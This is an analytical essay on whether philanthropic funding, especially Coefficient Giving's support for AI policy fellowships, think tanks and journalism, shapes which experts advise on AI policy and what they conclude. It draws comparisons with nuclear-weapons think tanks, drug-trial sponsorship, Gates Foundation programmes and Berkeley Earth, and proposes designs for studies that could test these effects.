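The career of Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, shows how the stages connect. He left CSET for the Biden White House, where he oversaw technology and national security policy, and then became head of RAND, a much older and larger think tank. In April and May 2023, Coefficient gave RAND a total of $15.5 million for AI and biosecurity work, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, also moved to RAND. CSET and RAND both host Horizon fellows.

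None of these moves is improper, and Washington careers in most subjects follow the same pattern. But each post qualifies its holder for the next, so one funder's judgement about a person can influence many of that person's later appointments.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism applies the fellowship model to newsrooms. It teaches early-career reporters how AI works and helps fund their work at news organisations, where editors decide what to publish. Coefficient is one of Tarbell's funders, and people in the AI industry have complained about this. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which Irwin wrote about Congress.

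Tarbell's results should be easier to check than Horizon's, because reporters' articles are public and carry their names, while congressional fellows' memos are private. A researcher could compare what a newsroom published about AI before, during and after a fellow's stay, and count how often the stories dealt with catastrophic risk, jobs or copyright. No such study seems to exist yet, so claims about Tarbell's influence on coverage, whether hopeful or hostile, rest on examples.

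### Do fellows push the funder's views?

Critics of Horizon make two claims that are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. The first is that fellows promote Coefficient's opinions in the offices where they work. The second is that the programme selects people who are already alike.

The case for the first claim rests mostly on fellows' access to lawmakers. In 2023, the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Coefficient's website said fellows would help draft legislation, and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI.

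Politico found no instance of a fellow pressing a position on a reluctant senator. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said their senators made their own decisions. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about computer chips and scientific research. These offices have an obvious reason to deny outside influence, but some of the details they gave are specific enough to be credible.

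The pattern of placements doesn't show whether fellows have an effect. Senators who lead on AI are the most likely to ask for an AI fellow, so fellows would cluster in those offices even if they changed nothing.

The clearest case of advocacy in Politico's investigation did not involve the fellowship. While working at RAND, Alstott drew up a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. RAND said its donors had no effect on its recommendations. Whether or not that is true, the case concerns a think tank's relations with Congress and is not evidence of how fellows behave.

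The study of judges gives some reason to take a subtler version of the claim seriously. Nobody told the judges how to rule, but their decisions still seem to have moved towards their teachers' beliefs. A fellow who has learned to see AI mainly as a question of catastrophic risk might put that risk first in every briefing and sincerely believe the advice is neutral.

But the comparison is limited because Manne taught a body of doctrine, while Horizon's training, as Zwetsloot describes it, is mostly about how Washington works. Judges also decide cases themselves, while fellows write advice that others can ignore.

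Researchers could test the claim with the method Ash and colleagues used. They would compare an office's bills, letters and hearing questions before and after a fellow arrived with those of offices that got a fellow later. With about 100 fellows spread over many kinds of office, only a large effect would show up clearly.

### Does selection alone make the pool uniform?

Selection can narrow a field even if every fellow behaves impeccably. It can also do so when no single step looks biased.

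Suppose that one in five qualified people shares the funder's main concern, so the odds are 1 to 4. The pipeline has four stages: taking a course, applying for a fellowship, winning it and getting a job afterwards. If people who share the concern are 1.5 times as likely as others to get through each stage, their odds increase about fivefold over the four stages, to roughly 5 to 4. They would then make up about 56 percent of those who reach the end, even though an audit of any single stage would find only a modest difference.

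The numbers are invented, but there is some direct evidence of a tilt in Horizon's early years. In a document last updated in August 2022, Coefficient said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the fellowship left out the passage, and by 2023 both organisations denied screening for beliefs.

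Recruitment matters as well as screening, because even a perfectly neutral reviewer can only choose from the people who apply. Horizon has advertised on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, in a post called *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Readers of that forum are far more likely than the average engineer to share Coefficient's concerns.

More recent evidence suggests that the fellowship recruits from a wider pool. In 2026, Binghamton and Rutgers posted notices about it on their careers pages, which reach students who may never have heard of effective altruism. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised an event that Horizon ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Past participants have gone on to the think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and to Horizon's own programme.

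This broadens the pool by party more clearly than by opinion about AI. A conservative and a liberal fellow might disagree about taxes and immigration but both think catastrophe is the greatest danger from AI. The choice of subjects probably has an effect too. Coefficient's work on catastrophic risk centres on two technologies, AI and biotechnology, and people who specialise in them may worry about them more than most.

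Manne's course drew judges from both parties and admitted them in order of application, so selection can't explain much of what happened to them, and the teaching probably explains more. At Horizon, by contrast, selection is the likelier influence, because the training is fairly practical and the applicant pool may already lean in one direction. The evidence for that lean is suggestive for 2022 and thin for 2026. An anonymous survey could settle whether the lean exists if it asked applicants and fellows how they rank the risks of AI, and put the same questions to fellows at TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

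A uniform pool of fellows would matter more where fellows have fewer expert colleagues. A committee has its own technical staff, but a fellow in a House member's office may be the only specialist there. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is now recruiting an AI fellow directly for his own staff, and Irwin reports that other members are expected to do the same.

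## Whether funding changes conclusions

A funder can choose a field's questions and train its people without changing any of their findings. Critics of foundations often make the stronger charge that researchers reach the conclusions their funders want, and they usually cite agreement between grantees and funders as evidence. But that agreement can have several causes, not all of them troubling.

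### Why grantees agree with their funders

Sometimes a funder, or a manager worried about the funder, orders a researcher to rewrite a passage, drop a project or cancel an event. In self-censorship, the researcher leaves out or softens something they believe, without being told to, because they expect the funder to dislike it. In perspective filtering, all the grantees write what they think, but people with other views don't get the money to write. In honest agreement, the researcher and the funder reached the same view independently, and the researcher would have published it anyway. Critics often treat this as distortion too, although it isn't.

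Each explanation calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would reveal it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered changes | Drafts, emails, contracts and witnesses | Witnesses who still need the funder may stay quiet |
| Self-censorship | Analysts who say one thing anonymously and another in print, especially before a renewal | People may not admit it, or even notice it |
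| Perspective filtering | Successful applicants who already agreed with the funder more often than rejected ones did | Foundations rarely publish lists of rejected applicants |
| Honest agreement | Experts without ties to the funder who reach the same conclusion about as often | Those experts may have trained in programmes the funder built |

Filtering is easy to confuse with honest agreement. Suppose 100 experts study AI policy and 30 of them favour licensing advanced AI. A funder pays 20 of the experts to work on the subject full-time, and 15 of those 20 favour licensing. Lawmakers who mostly meet the full-time experts will think that three-quarters of the profession wants licensing, even though nobody has lied, held back or been pressured. The distortion comes from which experts are funded, so examining researchers one at a time can't reveal it.

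Funding can also change what people sincerely believe, as Henry Manne's economics course seems to have done with judges. Comparing someone's views before and after a grant would reveal such a change, but not whether persuasion or fear caused it.

The usual disclaimer about donors covers only some of the ways funding can affect conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study, names Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and Longview among the donors to the centre that produced it, and says that donors have no influence over RAND's findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but donors still help to decide which centres can afford to produce studies, even if they never see a draft.

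### Nuclear weapons think tanks

The most direct research on these mechanisms in a policy field is Egeland and Pelopidas's *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They checked who funded 45 of the world's leading foreign policy and defence think tanks, then interviewed people who had given or received such money.

They took the top 40 think tanks in each of two categories of a University of Pennsylvania ranking for 2017, which gave 53 in total because some appeared in both. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one that worked mainly on corruption. They then looked for two kinds of donor with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons: companies that help to make or maintain the weapons, and the 39 governments whose security strategies explicitly rely on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member at the time.

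Of the 45 think tanks, 58 percent listed money from the companies, 91 percent listed money from the governments, and 56 percent listed both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that effectively all of them took money from an interested party. By these percentages, only 42 of the 45 listed money from either source, but nine were linked to such governments or part of them, which may explain the gap.

Some think tanks got nearly all their money from interested donors and others only a small fraction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, ranked first for defence, listed 11 weapons companies that together gave it between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in the 2018 fiscal year. The records seldom showed which programme received a gift. The definition of an interested government is also so broad that a Danish grant to the Brookings Institution counts, whatever Brookings spent it on. So the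 91 percent figure shows that such money is common but is little help in judging pressure on nuclear analysis.

#### What the interviews add

The interviews, from 2020 and 2021, provide more information about influence. Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and to four people who had managed grants: two for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation.

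Direct pressure was relatively rare, though some cases were serious. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another analyst had worked for a think tank that closed when a government that relies on nuclear deterrence suddenly stopped funding it. The analyst was sure the government was reacting to the think tank's critical work.

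All but one or two of the analysts admitted to self-censorship. When the interviewers asked one of them about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, the analyst answered "all the time". A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its "ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". The manager at the weapons company hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests.

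Egeland and Pelopidas nonetheless consider filtering the most important of the three. One analyst said that "all the funders have broadly the same view" on their topic and that there was no money for questioning nuclear deterrence. Analysts who support deterrence may believe everything they write, but they might not have had the job if they believed otherwise.

The analysts disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought that having to please them all reduced reports to a banal consensus, while another felt freer with several. A third worked closely with a single main funder but was somewhat reassured that the funder couldn't easily withdraw the money. This suggests that the terms of a grant matter as well as the number of donors.

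#### Limits of the study

The ranking of the three mechanisms rests on interviews with 13 people and on argument. Some interviewees suggested others, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The analysts had all worked at think tanks, so the sample left out anyone who was filtered out before being hired. Egeland and Pelopidas did not compare the think tanks' recommendations with their donors' positions. That would have been hard, because nearly every think tank took the money, leaving few others for comparison. They present their findings as support for a plausible hypothesis rather than as proof.

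Other counts of defence money have the same gap. Responsible Statecraft (2021) published research on nuclear industry gifts to think tanks but conceded that it couldn't tell how the money had influenced their work. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' recommendations, but did not try to establish cause. Both come from the Quincy Institute, which itself argues for military restraint.

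The nuclear study is hard to apply to AI mainly because it covers only donors who want to keep nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas left donors who want to reduce or abolish the weapons to later research, remarking that these donors' money seemed tiny by comparison. MacArthur, one of the two large foundations in the field, was already leaving. Although its founders' wealth comes from technology, Coefficient Giving is more like the donors the study left out than like Lockheed Martin, because its stated aim is to reduce the dangers of AI.

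Reform-minded donors can still filter whom they fund, and grantees who need a renewal can still censor themselves out of fear, since neither requires the donor to have a profit motive. A foundation convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe will probably fund people who agree. It also has more reason than a weapons maker to want accurate research, because it plans to act on the results. The weapons company's manager openly said that the company had little interest in the research itself. The nuclear study therefore gives good reason to look for filtering and self-censorship in AI policy, but no estimate of how much of either to expect.

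### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has much better measurements, because many studies with different sponsors address the same kind of question about a drug. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on the subject, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and medical device studies with those that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
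|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio divides the rate in industry-sponsored studies by the rate in the others. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 of 100 sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show anything.

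The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of quality, and did better on one, blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Cochrane concludes that the bias enters in ways these checks miss. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists possible ways, including how sponsors frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. For example, a company might test its new drug against too low a dose of a rival's.

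The review rates the evidence of bias as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions, so its senior author, Lisa Bero, was putting it a bit strongly when she called the evidence definitive. Companies may pay for trials of the products they have most reason to believe in, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But that would not explain why the conclusions in sponsored studies match the results less often than in other studies.

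Foundation funding probably changes conclusions less than drug company funding does. A drug company can earn a great deal from one favourable trial, and it often runs the trial itself. A foundation usually pays someone else to do the research and has no sales that depend on the results.

Policy research also leaves more room for bias in one respect. A drug trial has a planned method and numerical results, so a reader can check the conclusion against the numbers. Comparing licensing with legal liability for AI companies takes dozens of judgements that can't be checked this way. The 1.34 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for think tanks, and the true figure for them could be higher or lower. The more useful finding for AI policy is that studies can pass the usual quality checks and still favour their funders.

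### The Gates Foundation and malaria

The best-known complaint about a foundation's effect on scientific judgement came from Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO) malaria programme, who wrote in a memo that the Gates Foundation's money was stifling a diversity of views. The foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research between 2000 and early 2008, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008).

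In the memo, which *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* quotes, Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked, and that each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". He also thought it dangerous that the Gates Foundation was so determined to have its favoured research guide health policy. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports that the memo went to the heads of health agencies, who were asked whether they had had similar struggles. The foundation rejected the charge.

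Kochi described a kind of self-censorship in which scientists hold back criticism of one another, regardless of what the funder wants. If everyone qualified to review a study depends on the same grants, an independent reviewer may be hard to find.

Kochi had a stake in the matter, because the foundation's rise threatened his agency's authority. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) relays a complaint that he had rushed out a dubious report of 50 to 60 percent falls in child deaths in three African countries. The paper that quotes his memo also criticises Gates-funded research on cervical cancer.

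#### The dispute over treating infants

*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) gives a fuller picture of what the foundation's money did in those years. It follows a dispute over giving infants preventive doses of a malaria drug at their vaccination visits, drawing on documents and 29 interviews with foundation staff, researchers, and WHO officials and advisers.

In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that the treatment cut malaria episodes by 59 percent. Two years later the foundation funded a consortium, which included staff from WHO and UNICEF, to study the treatment further. The consortium planned to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. One interviewee recalled a date, known as the "green line", when everyone would bring their evidence. The interviewee said the biggest error was assuming in advance that the data would support going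 ahead.

A WHO expert group reviewed 11 studies and recommended the treatment in October 2006, when three of the trials were still unpublished. Trial results that became available in early 2007 showed severe adverse reactions. WHO cancelled the last stage of its review, and the experts withdrew their recommendation in October 2007. By then the foundation, frustrated by the delay, had asked the US Institute of Medicine for a separate evaluation. The institute judged the treatment "worthy of further investment" in July 2008, and WHO's experts endorsed the treatment in April 2009. Interviewees suggested that the institute's review did not influence the experts' decision.

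The foundation clearly influenced which treatment got attention and how fast people expected a decision. It did not get the decision on its timetable, and nothing in this history shows that researchers changed their results to please it. But WHO officials came to see the consortium as advocates as well as investigators, and some doubted that it had checked thoroughly enough for side effects in its trials. The grant's promise of a policy outcome thus made the research harder to trust, whether or not the research was flawed.

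The foundation also funded trials of a similar treatment for older children, given during the malaria season. Those researchers formed no consortium with a policy agenda, and WHO recommended the treatment in 2012 with little conflict. Since both sets of studies had the same funder, the difference may be partly due to how the foundation set up the grants. But the treatment for older children also had stronger evidence. It prevented about 75 percent of cases across the trials, compared with 30 percent for the infant treatment, partly because the trials in older children took place in a narrow region with similar malaria seasons.

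#### What followed

In 2011, partly because of this dispute, WHO began to reform how it made malaria policy. It set up a new advisory committee, which had published terms of reference and first met in 2012. National governments decided for themselves whether to treat infants. *Perception of Malaria Chemoprevention Interventions in Infants and Children* found only one country, Sierra Leone, that used the treatment routinely. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Senegal had tried it and decided against it, in part because their trial results were unconvincing.

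*Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, a more recent interview study, reports that a single unnamed philanthropic organisation still supplies more than half of the operating budget of WHO's malaria programme and pays for key staff. Interviewees inside and outside WHO said that donors do not directly influence its policy decisions, and some credited the advisory committee with preventing this. One interviewee added that by giving money for specific projects, "in a way, you are defining the tune".

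Testing Kochi's central charge would mean comparing how Gates-funded scientists and other scientists reviewed the same malaria studies, and nobody seems to have done this. Some support comes from another subject, in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, written by a professor who served on a working group that the Gates Foundation paid a Washington think tank to run. The group was supposed to weigh several ways of rewarding companies that develop vaccines, but the professor felt it became "a cheering squad" for one economist's plan. This is one dissenter's account, though it fits Kochi's description of experts who protect a shared project without the funder telling them to.

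### When the findings went against the funder

#### The Gates teaching programme

The same foundation has also funded an unfavourable evaluation of its own work. In 2009 it began a programme to improve teaching in three American school districts and four charter school networks. Schools were to rate teachers by observing lessons and measuring pupils' progress, then use the ratings to decide on hiring, pay, training and dismissal. The foundation asked RAND and the American Institutes for Research to find out whether this worked.

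*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) reported that the programme had failed to meet its goals for pupils. With minor exceptions, test results and dropout rates were not dramatically better than at similar schools outside the programme. Their summary, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (2019), puts total spending at $597 million, of which the foundation gave $237 million. By the end, most sites rated 1 to 2 percent of their teachers ineffective. Reading improved in some high schools, but mathematics for younger pupils got worse in the charter networks.

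Most of the states involved introduced similar rules for all their schools during the programme, so the comparison measures only what the programme added to those rules. The reforms may also have needed more time. But Stecher and colleagues still questioned the foundation's basic idea. They named a "flawed theory of action" as one possible reason for the failure and suggested that a near-exclusive focus on teaching might not be enough.

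RAND was in a good position to do this. According to Egeland and Pelopidas, it received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018, so it could survive a quarrel with the Gates Foundation. The evaluation also had outcomes that others could measure and schools to compare them with. A small AI policy group has neither advantage if it gets most of its budget from one funder and writes about laws that no country has tried.

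#### The Berkeley Earth temperature study

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the evidence for global warming. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to re-examine the world's temperature records. The Charles Koch Foundation, set up by an oil billionaire, gave $150,000, which made it the project's biggest private backer, according to WVU Law's *Berkeley Panel Concludes that Global Warming Is "Real"* (2011). The foundation had also supported efforts to oppose mainstream climate science.

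In 2011 Muller concluded that global warming was real and that earlier estimates of it were right. A year later he wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause. Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* describes the second analysis, which used 14.4 million monthly temperature averages from more than 44,000 sites. A spokeswoman for the Charles Koch Foundation said its grantees have full control over their findings. In a television interview that the foundation later posted (Charles Koch Foundation, 2017), Muller said its staff "never once indicated to us what they hoped we would find".

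The foundation had backed a known critic of the existing research, so perspective filtering would have predicted the opposite result. Muller accepted data that contradicted his expectations. But this was easier than it would be in most policy work, because NASA and other bodies already had their own temperature records, and a false result would have met well-informed objections. Muller's group also published its data and programs for anyone to check.

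The project didn't depend on Koch either. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* lists a wide range of donors, including the Energy Foundation, the US Department of Energy, and a climate research fund created by Bill Gates. Most gave unrestricted grants.

On policy, the project was closer to some of its donors. Berkeley Earth planned to bring industry and environmental groups together in support of natural gas as a temporary replacement for dirtier fuels, especially in China. Its donors include the foundation of a natural gas trade association. The project may have chosen this aim on its merits, and the gas industry may have given money because it already agreed. But the recommendation, unlike the temperature findings, depended on political and economic judgements that measurements could not settle.

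These two studies show that researchers sometimes don't find what their funders want, but they can't show how often this happens. They also suggest that conclusions are probably safest from a funder's influence when others can check them against data and the researcher has other income. Much of AI safety policy can't be checked this way because it concerns systems and disasters that do not yet exist, and some of its organisations lack other income.

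### Research on AI funding

No published study appears to test whether the foundations that fund AI policy work affect its conclusions. Most of the related research is about companies:

- *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 AI papers and found that work funded by large technology companies has growing influence on citations. Its measures concern who cites whom, not what the papers conclude.
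- *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' role in academic AI ethics with the tobacco industry's role in health research. It finds cause for concern in the resemblance.
- *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that five of the 17 people who wrote another paper on AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. This is a conflict of interest, but the effect on the paper's argument is unknown.
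- The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of news articles that identified 27 patterns of corporate influence on AI policy.

It would be unfair to hold Coefficient responsible for what technology companies do. The lack of a study is also not evidence that foundation money has no effect.

### How to test the effect in AI policy

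A workable study would pair organisations that Coefficient funds with organisations that it doesn't, matched as closely as possible on country, size, subject and political leaning, and compare their recommendations. The best comparison group would be applicants that Coefficient narrowly rejected, but only Coefficient could supply their names.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on papers from a long list of AI safety organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Researchers could start the sample with this list, but it covers groups that represent AI safety, so they would have to find many of the unfunded organisations elsewhere.

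The documents should answer the same question at about the same time, because otherwise a difference in subject might look like a difference in opinion. Replies to a government consultation would work well. For example, the consultation on the 2025 US AI Action Plan drew comments from industry and civil society.

#### Blind coding

Before anyone reads the documents, the researchers should publish a list of the recommendations they think Coefficient favours. Otherwise, they could label whatever its grantees recommend as the funder's view.

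An assistant would then remove names, logos and funding statements from every document. Two coders who don't know who wrote a document would separately record whether it supports, opposes or ignores each policy on a fixed list, with policies such as licensing, legal liability, limits on chip exports or a pause in development. Recording what a document ignores is important because filtering and self-censorship can both lead it to leave a policy out. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a tool for analysing AI policy at scale, might save some of the work of designing this scheme. At the end, the coders should guess which organisations Coefficient funds, and guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

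#### Separating the explanations

To show why the two groups differ, the study also needs documents from before each organisation's first grant, so that it can compare changes over time as the study of Manne's judges did. Suppose the figures for support for licensing were these:

| | Before the first grant | After the first grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded organisations | 62% | 70% | +8 points |
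| Matched unfunded organisations, same years | 38% | 40% | +2 points |
| Gap | 24 points | 30 points | +6 points |

In this invented example, 24 points of the final gap existed before the funding began. That would suggest filtering, since the funder chose groups that already leaned toward its views. The other six points appeared after it began. Pressure, self-censorship, sincere persuasion or newly hired staff could each have caused them.

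The timing of grants can help distinguish self-censorship from filtering. If analysts hold back out of fear, agreement with the funder should be strongest shortly before a renewal and in organisations that get most of their budget from Coefficient. Filtering alone gives no reason to expect a rise before renewals. Researchers could also survey analysts anonymously on the same policies. Funded analysts who support licensing in print but doubt it in the survey are probably censoring themselves, especially if unfunded analysts show no such difference.

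To test for honest agreement, the researchers would put the same questions to economists, lawyers and computer scientists who have written about AI regulation but never taken Coefficient's money. If 68 percent of them favoured licensing, the 70 percent among grantees would look unremarkable, but if 35 percent did, filtering would look more likely. The researchers should report experts with company funding separately, since they may lean the other way for their own reasons.

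The biggest practical problem is that the field may be too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 50 percent support for a policy, a study needs about 90 organisations in each group, and AI safety policy may not have that many comparable ones. Collecting several documents from each organisation helps only a little, because they tend to repeat the same views. A first study could therefore detect a large effect, but finding no difference would not rule out a moderate one.

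## Perceived independence and legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is how far outsiders accept a field's experts as independent and entitled to be heard. It depends on what an audience believes, so it may not reflect whether the work is sound or biased. Some WHO officials distrusted the malaria consortium that the Gates Foundation funded, although nothing suggests that its researchers altered their results. A National Academy of Sciences panel repeated the conclusions of the 1958 study of India's population, although those conclusions followed largely from the study's assumptions.

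Whether analysts are independent is also a separate question from whether they are entitled to their influence. Someone might accept that a think tank's analyst is honest and still object that a billionaire's grantees get more of Congress's time than anyone else.

### How readers treat funding disclosures

The best-known experiment on funding disclosures is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers approached 503 board-certified American internists, and 269 took part. The doctors read short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied both the rigor of each trial, through features such as its size, blinding, dropout rate and length, and the funding disclosure, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or was missing.

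The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones, and they were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the strong ones. But when a company had funded a trial, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect of company funding was similar for strong and weak trials, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

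The researchers found this worrying. They thought a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than who paid for it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), an essay on NEJM's own blog, took the doctors' side.

The doctors have a good defence, because Cochrane's later review found that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product in ways the usual quality checks don't detect. Suppose half of new drugs work, and a rigorous independent trial gives a favourable result for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 10 percent of those that don't. A favourable result then means the drug has an 89 percent chance of working. If the sponsor's design choices raise those rates to 85 and 20 percent, the chance falls to 81 percent. A doctor should therefore trust the sponsored trial somewhat less but not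 ignore it.

Later experiments have not found the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large impact on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic, and naming a company as the funder made no difference to how reliable or relevant they found it. They were more critical when the result was positive. Psychiatrists who received visits from company representatives or money from companies found the trial more credible.

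One possible reason for the difference is that the American internists knew the experiment was about funding, and may therefore have paid more attention to it than they would in practice. The later results also don't rule out a small effect. Overall, there is decent evidence that a disclosure can reduce trust, but little evidence that it reliably does.

Disclosure also leaves readers to judge whether funding influenced the work, which is hard. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* summarises earlier research in which conflicts of interest acted subconsciously and disclosing them did not remove the bias. Patients in a trial may not be able to tell whether a conflict matters. A congressional aide reading a report on AI has the same difficulty, because a list of donors doesn't show how much each gave or what would have happened if the report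 had displeased them.

These experiments tested doctors' reactions to drug companies, so they are only a rough guide to how lawmakers react to foundations. The extra trust in NIH funding suggests that people care whether a funder has something to gain. A foundation might receive similar trust, but probably only while its audience thinks it has nothing to gain.

### How funders built a network on teacher quality

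A reader who checks the funding of one report may still miss that several reports have the same funder. American schools provide a well-studied example. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required little more of a qualified teacher than a degree and a state certificate. Within about 15 years, three-quarters of states had adopted teacher evaluation systems that used pupils' progress on tests. The most disputed method was the value-added model, which statistically estimates how much each teacher contributes to pupils' scores.

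Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange studied how the Gates and Broad foundations promoted this change. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compared the foundations' grants in 2005 and 2010, interviewed foundation officials, and recorded who testified to Congress on teacher quality. They noted when two or more witnesses cited the same research report.

Anthony Cody, a former teacher and a critic of the foundations, quotes the main results. Adjusted for inflation, grants to local nonprofits fell by 59 percent, while grants for national advocacy rose by 140 percent to nearly $60 million. The recipients included the American Enterprise Institute on the right, the Center for American Progress on the left, and the National Urban League, a civil rights group. A member of Congress could hear from all three without realising that they shared a funder.

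In 2003, about 15 percent of the witnesses who testified on teacher quality came from organisations funded by the Gates Foundation, and by 2011 the share was nearly 60 percent. Some of these groups testified five or six times over 12 years. In a few states, the foundation also created its own local advocacy groups on teacher quality, according to an interview published by FutureEd, a think tank.

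The foundations also had close ties to the government. Several former Gates Foundation officials took senior posts in President Obama's Department of Education and helped draft Race to the Top, a competition for $4.35 billion in federal grants. The competition gave states a strong incentive to link teachers' evaluations to test scores.

#### Many witnesses, few reports

The witnesses relied on a small body of research. Diane Ravitch, another prominent critic of the foundations, quotes at length on her blog (2021) from a 2018 paper by Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange. Between 2000 and 2016, witnesses cited only nine reports three or more times, and only one of the nine was peer-reviewed.

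The fourth most cited was *The Widget Effect*, which The New Teacher Project, an advocacy group, published in 2009 with money from Gates, Walton and two other foundations. It criticized schools for rating almost all teachers the same and called for evaluations that used test scores. Education Secretary Arne Duncan cited it in a speech within a month.

Even if the complaint about ratings is true, the remedy may not be a good one. RAND's 2018 evaluation found that a similar programme did not meet its goals for pupils. Citations of *The Widget Effect* by several witnesses show that the report has spread through their network, but don't add evidence that its remedy works.

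Some people inside the foundations knew that the research they funded might not look independent. One Gates informant described hiring someone to write a report and setting up a commission to vet it, but added that "you pretty much know what the report is going to say". Christopher Lubienski, who led a separate study of education think tanks, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the main job of some newer groups is to collect, package and promote research that fits their funders' agendas, and that they don't necessarily produce any themselves.

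The network's messages also met little organised opposition. Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange found that people with other views did not cite one another or coordinate as much as the network's members did. Some researchers doubted value-added models, but Congress heard from them as separate individuals. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023) also connects the reform's wide political support to selective use of research, and describes how the enthusiasm later faded.

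#### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Reckhow told the education magazine Kappan that receiving Gates money was one of the strongest predictors, probably the strongest, of whether a witness spoke in favour of teacher evaluation. A witness's political party mattered less. *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021), which used 60 interviews and testimony from 2003 to 2015, also found that witnesses from grant-funded groups were more likely to support teacher evaluation. Whether a witness mentioned specific research made no difference.

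The competing explanation, that Gates and Broad funded people who already agreed with them, has considerable support. The idea was older than the network. *Gates Foundation Places Big Bet on Teacher Agenda* (Sawchuk, 2013) begins with a paper on teacher quality that Harvard professor Thomas Kane co-wrote in 2006, two years before the foundations moved toward national advocacy. Politicians in both parties already supported holding schools to account for test results. A foundation that wanted to influence Congress would naturally fund groups that Congress already invited.

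The Gates Foundation could also fund far more organisations after Warren Buffett added $30 billion to its endowment in 2006. Even if committees had kept inviting the same groups, the proportion with Gates money would probably have risen.

*Building Consensus* (Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues, 2019) provides some further support for the rival reading. It uses coded statements from 200 congressional hearings to link people who backed the same policies. Think tanks, foundations and other go-between groups were no more likely than members of Congress to back teacher effectiveness policies. During the Obama years, government officials were the most likely to back them.

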